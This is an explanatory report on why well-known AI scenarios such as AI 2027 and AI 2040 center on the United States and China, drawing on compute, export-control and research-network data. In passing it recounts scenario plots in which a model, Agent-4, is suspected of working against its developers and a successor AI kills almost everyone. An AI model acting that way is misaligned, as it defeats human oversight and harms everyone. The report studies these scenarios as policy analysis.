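# US–China rivalry and the missing regions in scenarios of advanced AI

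## Scenarios, frontier AI and the countries that build it

Scenarios of advanced AI are structured accounts of how the technology, and the world around it, could develop over the coming years. Think tanks, governments and independent forecasters write them to explore consequences, usually for policymakers. The best known in English is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published in 2025. It follows OpenBrain, an invented US company, and a Chinese national project a few months behind it. In one ending, OpenBrain's AI kills everyone. In the other, a committee of company executives and US officials gains control of a superintelligent system and gives China's AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. The published summary does not mention Kenya, India or Germany. The only place it mentions besides the US and China is Taiwan, as a source of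 chips for China to smuggle.

In this two-power framing, the United States and China decide the future of AI and everyone else reacts. Whether that is a fair simplification depends partly on who makes and controls the inputs to AI and partly on what a scenario is for.

### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A scenario describes what would follow from a chosen set of assumptions, whether or not its writers think that outcome likely. A forecast gives a number or a probability for a dated event, so later events can prove it wrong. A recommendation advises somebody to act. Foresight is the broader term for organised work on possible futures, including scenarios, expert surveys, roadmaps and technology outlooks.

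Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, present both scenarios and forecasts. The scenarios come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and describe AI progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating up to 2030. Each has a historical analogue. The stall is compared to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, and the acceleration to DNA sequencing, which became cheaper and faster after 2000. The OECD judged all four scenarios plausible but did not assign them probabilities. The forecasts include a pilot study in which specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that six years' worth of AI progress would be compressed into two over the next few years, while skilled generalist forecasters put it at 8%.

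Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but researchers at Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, advise governments to practise "managed interdependence". This means identifying which foreign suppliers they rely on at each stage of AI production, spreading the risk among several partners, and requiring compatibility between suppliers in public purchasing.

In practice writers mix these forms. The AI Futures Project attached a forecast of dates to AI 2027 and drew general lessons from it, among them that a race to superintelligence "will end in war, a deal, or effective surrender". Readers who treat such a scenario as a forecast are likely to treat its choice of countries as one too. The OECD's four courses avoid that problem by leaving out countries. They describe what AI systems can do in 2030 but not who owns them.

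### Four ways to build one

The simplest form of scenario is a single timeline told in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, wrote an early example, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. The writer of such a narrative has to say what happens next and why, and readers can check it against events month by month. But it follows only one path, or two if the story branches, and a country that the writer leaves out of the opening chapters seldom appears later.

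A two-by-two matrix builds scenarios from two uncertainties. A planner might pair fast or slow AI progress with few or many countries able to build leading models, then write a story for each of the four combinations. The scenarios are easy to remember, but they tend to leave out anything not on the two axes.

Morphological analysis handles more variables by combining all their possible values. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels used it to prepare a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, and documented the steps. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 possible worlds. It then discarded those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types. CFG says the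 results are "not predictive".

CFG's choice of variables does much to determine which countries its scenarios cover. Two of the nine directly concern the United States and China: whether the American lead is under a year, and whether both governments have launched large projects to outpace each other. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including those two and the European Union, sign a binding agreement to restrict development. None is specific to India, the Gulf or Africa. A Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan was among the original 25 variables, but CFG set it aside as a cause further upstream. CFG also left out worlds in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought such worlds unlikely. Countries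 without a leading developer might gain most in the worlds CFG left out.

In a tabletop exercise, participants play presidents, ministers and company heads, and their decisions become the plot as a facilitator advances the timeline. Players surprise one another in ways that a lone writer rarely manages, but a country makes no decisions in the story if nobody plays it.

### The vocabulary of frontier AI

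A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A country can therefore be behind the frontier today with a model that would have led the world two years ago.

Most frontier models are closed. They run on computers that the developer controls, users reach them over the internet, and the developer or its government can cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can then download them and run the model on sufficient hardware, and the developer cannot recall it. An open-weight model is not always open source, since the developer may withhold the training data and code or restrict use of the model.

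Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task, but definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues reserve AGI for systems that equal or surpass humans on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses it for systems that can automate most human tasks, a lower bar. It also notes that superintelligence can mean either AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain or AI that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. Two scenarios can therefore give different dates for AGI only because they define it differently.

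Compute is the specialised chips and data centres needed to build and run AI. Developers use it for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the trained model responds to requests. Training the largest models takes a great deal of compute, concentrated among a few actors; Bengio and colleagues estimated the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million. Inference can spread more widely, but it also takes substantial compute, because recent models give better answers when they have more compute to reason with. A country that only wants to run AI therefore still needs a supply of chips.

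### From lithography machine to data centre

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the chips, which American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design. South Korean firms supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Packaging companies join the parts, and manufacturers build them into servers for data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. OpenAI's planned Stargate site, for example, has a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts.

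Several of these steps are chokepoints, controlled by so few suppliers that a cut-off would hurt everyone downstream. Replacing a supplier takes time, since a new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. Brookings identifies further chokepoints upstream, in minerals and energy, and downstream, in data, models and skilled people. A state may be strong at one point and dependent on others everywhere else. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML but no frontier model. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, therefore treat national control of AI as a series of trade-offs, one for each layer of hardware and software. They add that for a country behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

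Governments use chokepoints through export controls, which limit sales of chips, chip-making machines or models abroad. The United States has been expanding its controls on advanced computing, unevenly, since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Three decisions in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) show how much its actions vary. In January 2026 the bureau agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. In July it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive advanced chips there without a licence. In November it acted against Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries.

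### Hosting, owning and using compute

The November rule makes sense only if one separates three questions that discussions of national AI power often conflate: where compute is located, who owns it, and who may use it. For example, an American cloud company might own a data centre full of Nvidia chips outside Kuala Lumpur and rent capacity to a firm from Shanghai. A map of computing power could count that data centre as Malaysian by location, American by ownership, or Chinese by access.

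Location matters because a state has legal authority over what happens on its territory. Ownership matters because a state also has authority over its own companies, wherever they operate. Lawyers call these the territorial and nationality principles, and a single building can fall under both. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, tried to measure the overlap. They collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded who operated each one. (The operator runs the facility or sells cloud services from it, and need not be the legal owner.)

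American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total by value. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects, Chinese facilities are under-reported, and the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest projects of the past two years. They still support the paper's main point, that a government can build data centres at home and still leave a foreign government with legal power over them. The strength of that power depends on enforcement, existing treaties and whether the company cooperates.

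Access to a data centre can change while the building and its owner stay the same. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced American chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200 chips at their published specifications, which is a small fraction of a large data centre. The test is the customer's nationality, so the rule would cover the Shanghai firm in Kuala Lumpur even though no chip had entered China.

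Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the same BIS rule also makes sellers apply for a licence before they send advanced chips to Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. The bureau sees a heightened risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

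Governments that want to depend less on foreign AI companies can buy "sovereign" AI packages, often from those same companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell them, promising a customer state more control over its data, infrastructure and models. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed these packages and found that they often rearrange dependence on foreign suppliers.

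Many countries have little compute. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes research that divides the world into a "Compute North", with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South", which can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The division is based on where the infrastructure is located, so a country can belong to the Compute North even if foreigners own the machines there.

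### The positions in dispute

How much this matters depends on what one expects of AI. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, though they note that many experts hedge between them. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence, and whoever built it fares no better than anyone else. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order, so other states keep roughly the kinds of influence they have now.

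Writers on the geography of AI are similarly divided. Some think only the United States and China have the compute, talent and money to reach the frontier, so scenarios centered on those two countries are accurate enough. Others think it is misleading to describe AI development as a race, because that assumes the countries share a goal and that reaching it first brings a reward. A third group thinks other countries can change the outcome. These include middle powers, which have real economic or technical weight but cannot match the United States or China on their own, and countries in the Global South, a loose term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

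## What role each country plays in the best-known English-language scenarios

The full text of *AI 2027* names more countries than its summary. It mentions India, Israel, Russia and Britain, and covers the Middle East, Africa and South America in a single sentence. The criticism that it leaves out everyone but the United States and China is therefore not literally true. A more useful question is whether anything these other countries do affects what happens next.

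This section assigns each country one of four roles in each scenario. A country acts if its decisions change later events. It reacts if it only responds to what others have done, or tries something that makes no difference. It supplies if it matters to the plot for its chips or territory. Otherwise it is absent.

### Allies, spies and chip factories in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors wrote AI 2027 after about 25 tabletop exercises, with comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for predictive accuracy and did not recommend either ending, so the roles they give countries are claims about what would happen, not what should.

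The plot of AI 2027 depends on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenBrain uses each model to build the next, so a lead of a few months becomes hard to close. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the trained parameters of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails, because it started too late and had not infiltrated the right places. Russian spies routinely obtain algorithmic secrets from American companies, but AI 2027 describes these as of little use to a country "without a notable AGI project of their own". This explains much of the scenario's choice of which countries get major roles, since a state in this story needs a developer near the frontier before espionage, chips or talent can do it much good.

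In *AI 2027*, America's allies learn about the new models late and are "out of the loop" in May 2027. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external release as deployment and keeps its best models for its own research. A footnote adds that the European Union is in a similar position, since OpenBrain has not deployed those models there either. This is one of the more careful passages about other countries because it explains why they are left out. Britain and the EU have some leverage over a company that sells them a product, but little over a model the company uses only internally. In August the White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to Agent-3 to win their goodwill in case of a geopolitical conflict.

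Taiwan matters in AI 2027 for its chip factories. TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion in 2026, both powers move forces around the island after China steals the American AI model Agent-2, and Chinese hawks call for action again in August 2027. China does not attack in either ending, and Taiwan's government never makes a decision. Taiwanese chips also reach China. AI 2027 estimates that China doubles its AI compute in the year to mid-2026 by adding the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips: 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia hardware, 800,000 from Huawei's own production and 250,000 from legal imports.

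### After the October summits

In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's researchers suspect Agent-4, its newest model, of working against them. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. This coalition is the largest in the scenario and includes China, the only country that can rival the United States, but AI 2027 never mentions the summits again.

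AI 2027 describes in some detail how Americans decide what to do. The White House worries that the AI is misaligned, that OpenBrain has become too powerful and that people will lose their jobs. A joint committee of company and government representatives weighs the evidence against Agent-4, knowing that DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. Nobody on the committee mentions the summits. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, which AI 2027 attributes to public pressure and the members' own fears. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to carry on.

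Russia arguably plays a small part. In the scenario, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years turning Americans against AI, and they aid the backlash after the leak, which contributes to the vote to slow down. But the leak would probably have caused an outcry anyway, and the scenario does not suggest that the bots changed the result.

After the vote in the race ending, China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, but the US president refuses. Both countries hand over weapons design and factory management to their AIs, while the rest of the world watches "in horror". In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace under which a single successor will replace them both. Its official purpose is to help America and China flourish, "along with everyone else". The robot factories need more land, which other countries can now supply. New special economic zones open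 around the world, and countries readily accept them because early investors have become trillionaires. The successor AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

The slowdown ending in *AI 2027* contains the scenario's fullest account of the rest of the world, which takes three sentences. In February 2028 Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures", which never come. Some European leaders want an independent AI effort, but Europe still lacks the capabilities. The Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily, recognizing their growing irrelevance". Two months earlier, diplomats had considered a joint research project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Either could have given other governments a formal role, but the diplomats reached no agreement.

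The two countries' AIs negotiate a settlement with each other in July 2028. By 2030, foreign aid and a basic income have ended poverty even in developing countries, an AI-assisted coup has led to elections in China, and other states are joining a world government "under United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control".

The focus on two powers is therefore real, but the authors did not overlook other countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI becomes so important in the scenario that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI". If he is right, countries without frontier AI lose influence whatever they do.

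That reasoning is more convincing for 2029 than for October 2027. When the summits meet, people still run the governments, TSMC still makes most of America's chips, and the committee is divided 6–4, so two changed votes would have reversed its decision in the race ending. American allies could have threatened to withhold chips, chip-making machines or intelligence, and AI 2027 does not explain why none of them tries.

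### The undescribed fifth of the world's compute

In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. The scenario does not specify who has the remaining 20%, which is twice China's share.

The 20% of world compute that *AI 2027* leaves undescribed is twice China's share, but it presumably belongs to many owners under many governments, so it should not be counted as a third power. By contrast, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute, and more than half of that compute is at one site. According to a footnote in the scenario, even Washington can easily pool only 50 of the United States' 70 percentage points, because the rest sits in small clusters, runs critical services or is too difficult to secure. If the same proportion of the undescribed 20% could be pooled, it would come to about 14% of the world total.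 That still exceeds China's share, but pooling it would require dozens of governments to act together.

The rest of the world's share of AI compute may also be smaller than it looks. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027 this share will fall from 9% to 5% by ownership and from 18% to 11% by use, as the largest American companies outbuild everyone else. For 2024, Dean assigned about half of the chips owned in the rest of the world to Chinese users, because so many were in Malaysia and Singapore.

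The AI Futures Project has since lowered its already small estimate of the share of compute outside the United States and China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe and disputes the figures, reports that the project now puts 87% of 2026 compute in the United States and 11% in China. The project expects the two countries to hold roughly 100% between them by the end of the decade.

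| Estimate | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | 70% | 10% | 20%, by subtraction |
| Dean, end of 2027, by owner | 87% | 8% (four largest companies only) | 5% |
| Dean, end of 2027, by user | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| AI Futures Project's newer assumption for 2026, as reported by Europe 2031 | 87% | 11% | about 2% |

A small share of the world's AI compute can still be a large amount when the total is growing quickly. Dean expected the world's stock to grow from the equivalent of 8.5 million H100s at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027. By his figures, users outside the United States and China would then have about 11 million, more than the whole world had three years earlier. They could run many capable models with that, even if none of them could keep up in training new ones. AI 2027 says little about how they would use this compute,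 because its plot follows the few companies that use theirs to improve AI.

China can change the plot of AI 2027 because it has a developer close behind OpenBrain, a government able to concentrate resources on that developer, very good spies and nuclear weapons. A country without any of these would only react to events, even if it had more chips than China. China's role does not depend on its share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Europe 2031 notes that the Chinese share in the same database is about 11.5% when measured by electricity use.

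### Partners and saboteurs

Other American writers in the same tradition give allies a larger role. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before AI 2027. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence soon afterwards. In his scenario, China is the rival and could win by stealing American research or by building power stations and data centres faster.

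Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead a coalition of democracies, including Britain because it has Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because they are part of the chip supply chain. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He proposed a looser arrangement in which other countries would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up trying to build their own. He also opposed putting the largest data centres in the authoritarian states of the Gulf.

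In Aschenbrenner's account, allies have bargaining power because the United States is stronger with them than without them. In AI 2027, allies receive limited access to a model after the important decisions have been made. They do not choose the goal in either scenario. Aschenbrenner's coalition exists to help an American project succeed, and countries outside it can only accept the terms or refuse them.

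In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if one state seemed about to gain control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the effort. A rival could begin with espionage and cyberattacks on the leading project and, if those failed, might attack its data centres. This threat should deter any state from seeking dominance. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They also propose measures to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and advise the United States on how to stay competitive, including by making more chips at home in case China attacks Taiwan.

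The United States and China are again the main characters, but other countries could also play a part in deterrence, because disrupting a data centre takes far less than building a frontier model. Russia has cyber forces and long-range missiles, so on this account it could affect the outcome without an AGI project of its own. In AI 2027, the lack of such a project makes the secrets it steals useless. Whether other states could also affect the outcome depends on how easy sabotage is in practice, and it may be harder than the three authors suppose. In AI 2027, the United States tries to sabotage DeepCent with cyberattacks after the theft of Agent-2 but does no serious immediate damage, because the Chinese have disconnected their main site from outside networks.

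### Who makes the deal in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, comes closest to giving other countries a share in the result. Four of its six authors also worked on AI 2027. This time they describe what they want to happen. They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they predict that the later events in the story would follow if governments did. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group hopes to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries.

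The central event of the story is a 2029 agreement between the United States and China to avoid a race. A reader's outline, *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, sets out the steps. Each country declares its compute, and the whole world stops training new models but can keep running existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires every frontier company to publish its algorithms and provide access to its models. Because the leaders can no longer keep their methods secret, dozens of companies around the world catch up with them, and they all approach superintelligence slowly and in view of one another. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a counterpart to nuclear deterrence meant to keep AI progress reversible.

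In the outline, Washington and Beijing, "and by extension the rest of the world", make the first agreement. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that two governments might be enough because the companies that design advanced AI chips and the factories that make them are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The two governments tell these companies and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They then track down the chips already in use, most of which are in very large data centres, and move them to sites that both sides can audit.

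The essay describes control of the chip supply as easy, but that depends on Taiwan obeying two governments, one of which claims its territory. Taiwan might well comply, because it relies heavily on American protection. But the deal would need Taiwan's factories at least as much as the Chinese invasion plans in AI 2027 do, and Taiwan would have a strong reason to ask for something in return.

Other countries gain a good deal from Plan A once it is in force. A company in Paris or Bengaluru could study the best training methods instead of guessing at them. But it would still need chips, which would be licensed under a system designed by the United States and China. The authors compare Plan A with four alternatives, which they describe as the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence, but they don't list the options for any other country.

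The table applies the coding rule to both endings of AI 2027 and to Plan A. It leaves out *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* because they argue for policies and do not tell a continuous story.

| Country or region | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| China | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Taiwan | Supplies chips | Supplies chips | Supplies chips |
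| Britain and the EU | Reacts | Reacts | Reacts: joins the deal |
| Russia | Reacts | Reacts; its propaganda is a borderline case | Reacts: joins the deal |
| India | Reacts: joins the summits | Reacts: joins the summits | Reacts: joins the deal |
| Middle East | Reacts: Israel joins the summits | Reacts | Reacts: joins the deal |
| Africa | Absent by name | Reacts | Reacts: joins the deal |
| South America | Absent by name | Reacts | Reacts: joins the deal |

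The last column is the most debatable, because Plan A gives other governments some say after the deal begins. How much say they have depends on how the parties make decisions, a process that has drawn criticism. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the agreement is only a way of sharing information. Once transparency has exposed a risky training method, the parties ban it if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider it unsafe. The critic objects that this lets the strong use force with better information, whereas peers usually make agreements to settle disputes without force.

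How much influence smaller countries have depends on the weighting, which the phrase leaves open. If clout followed compute, and compute were distributed as the AI Futures Project now assumes, the United States would have a majority by itself. If clout also came from trade, armies or control of chip factories, a group of other countries might sometimes decide the result.

The critic anticipates the reply that Plan A was only meant to propose a channel through which the United States and China can exert force knowledgeably, and rejects it as false realism. In the scenario itself, the AI Futures Project makes a more general defence, asking critics to judge Plan A against the best existing plans for superintelligence, if they can find any, and not against "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody faces hard choices. That request is fair, since few proposals describe their own consequences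 in this much detail, but it leaves open how many votes India or Brazil would have.

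## The case for a story with two powers

A scenario writer who gives India or Brazil no vote can point to how little of the AI industry lies outside the United States and China. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) start from the claim that these two countries will control the future of AI. They write that the two together employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers, have 90% of its computing power and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other states combined. In past technological revolutions, countries behind the frontier could catch up gradually, but they expect AI to be different because its advantages compound. More compute makes better models, which bring in users and the revenue to pay for more compute.

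### Chips, researchers, money and models

The 90% figure matches a May 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in the United States and 15% in China. That estimate comes from a sample that covers only 10–20% of the world total, according to *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries.

Better figures now exist, though each measures something different. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips ended up. Epoch's ownership data assign chips to the companies that own them, wherever the chips are. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) counts top researchers by employer. Stanford University's annual AI Index tracks private investment and notable new models. *US vs China* reproduces the investment figures, and BestHub's *2026 AI Index* reproduces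 Stanford's model counts.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | 71% (five largest cloud companies only) | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | Epoch AI |
| Top AI researchers, by employer | 32% | 37% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | *US vs China* |
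| Notable models released, 2025 | 50 | 30 | BestHub |

Counted by location, the two countries together have 82% of compute, not 90%. The two figures come from methods too different to show that the share has fallen, and the American part is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, puts the United States at 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. According to the report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

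Smuggling makes the Chinese figures uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's total compute at 17.1 million H100 equivalents.

The two countries' shares of top researchers add up to 69%, which fits the figure in *The AI Divide*. China's share is growing faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the trend of the past ten years continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States two to one in 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that the flow of AI experts into the United States is slowing sharply. It also cites a 2025 study that found nearly all the researchers behind the main papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer,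 had studied or trained in China.

Private investment understates China's spending because the state pays for much of it. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates Chinese government spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology at $900 billion over a decade. The model counts include many systems well short of the frontier, but they show how few other countries compete. South Korea came third in 2025 with five models, and in 2024 all of Europe produced three. Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train the models in an Epoch database.

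The case for concentration is therefore strong, but the two powers are not equal. Countries other than the United States and China together have 18% of AI compute by location, which is nearly twice China's share and close to the share AI 2027 assumed they would have in August 2027. In 2024 private investors put only about twice as much money into AI in China as in Britain. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China's claim to second place depends more on its researchers and their models. BestHub reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

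### Two poles in AI research

Writers would have another reason to focus on the United States and China if other countries' AI research centered on them. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tested this with nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, and another 1.2 million papers that cite them. For each year, they built one network linking countries whose researchers had written papers together and another linking countries whose researchers had cited one another.

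Raw counts would have misled them, because countries that publish a lot have many partners. In 2021, for example, researchers in France wrote 198 papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. But the 52 papers made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5% of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each link with what chance would produce. For every year they generated 500 random networks in which each country kept, on average, its number of partners and its total number of joint papers or citations. They then gave each link a score:

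z = (w − E[w]) / σ

Here w is the observed number of joint papers or citations between two countries, E[w] is the average number in the random networks, and σ is the standard deviation across those networks. A score above 2 means two countries work together much more than their size alone would predict.

Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had such ties with 46 countries across several continents, and China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two powers had none with each other. Their researchers write more joint papers every year, but the number has grown more slowly than expected given their output, and the shortfall has widened since 2000.

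Gallo and colleagues then looked at how the 30 countries that publish most on AI had moved relative to these two poles. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. A larger group, including Brazil, Russia, Spain and Australia, moved closer to China. Five members of that group (India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) also moved away from the United States. Gallo and colleagues call France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel bridges because they moved closer to both. Most of these results held when the researchers repeated the analysis with other random models, though in one version Australia was also a bridge.

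The study supports a picture with two centres, but its design partly guarantees that result. The last step classifies countries only by their relations with the United States and China, so it could not have revealed a third pole. Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be becoming one. They also measure how ties are changing, which can hide how strong those ties still are. India, for example, has moved away from the United States but still works with it more than chance would predict. The papers the study analyses stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the American chip controls of October 2022.

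In these results, Taiwan's researchers shifted their co-authorship towards China and away from the United States over two decades, while Taiwan's security continued to depend on American protection. Co-authorship is therefore weak evidence of political alignment, or of which government could stop an AI project.

### Who can stop a frontier developer

Control over developers matters most if AI progress is fast. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Segal describes the AI world as bipolar. He writes that middle powers would never catch up if advanced models could improve themselves while development still required enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital.

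In such a world, the decisions that matter might all be made within a few months, too little time to negotiate a new treaty or build a new data centre. A government could affect the outcome only if it already had the power to give a frontier developer orders and enforce them, for example by seizing its computers or putting officials in charge of the company. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so on this argument only Washington and Beijing could slow, stop or seize them.

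In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He also thought every month of lead would matter for safety, because democracies and their rivals would take the greatest risks in a close race. If he is right, the gap between the two leading countries matters much more than what a third country wants.

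Other countries also depend on the two leaders for access to frontier AI. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that nobody can stockpile AI capabilities like oil or weapons, since each request to a frontier model needs a connection to somebody else's infrastructure. Running a foreign model in a domestic data centre helps only for a while, because the model falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. As an example of how Washington might use this power, they cite its reported suspension of a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 in a dispute over food safety standards. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), an earlier commentary by Leicht, describes the global AI order as still in flux but warns that the two powers may leave others little room once they settle on a course.

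This is the best argument for a two-power story, because it explains why China matters despite its small share of compute. It has two weak points. The first is that Washington and Beijing are not the only governments with authority over developers. Britain has authority over Google DeepMind's London headquarters, and other states have authority over the American data centres they host. None of them could shut down a whole company, but any of them might delay one.

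The home government may also not be in charge. Segal notes that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could take officials by surprise. In a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even as the US military was using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. The designation shows that Washington can put heavy pressure on a developer, but also that asking was not enough to get what it wanted. If a few executives can make the decisive choices before any official hears of them, the story still has few main actors, but they are companies rather than countries.

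### Turning AGI into power

The argument from speed also depends on the assumption that whoever has the most advanced AI can quickly turn it into power over others. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, questions that assumption while keeping the focus on two countries. It examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, a subject it describes as neglected. It stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists, without estimating whether or when it will arrive, and then uses what it calls "informed speculation", drawing on the history of US–China rivalry and of international relations.

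CNAS first asks whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. It interprets Chinese policy in four ways and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

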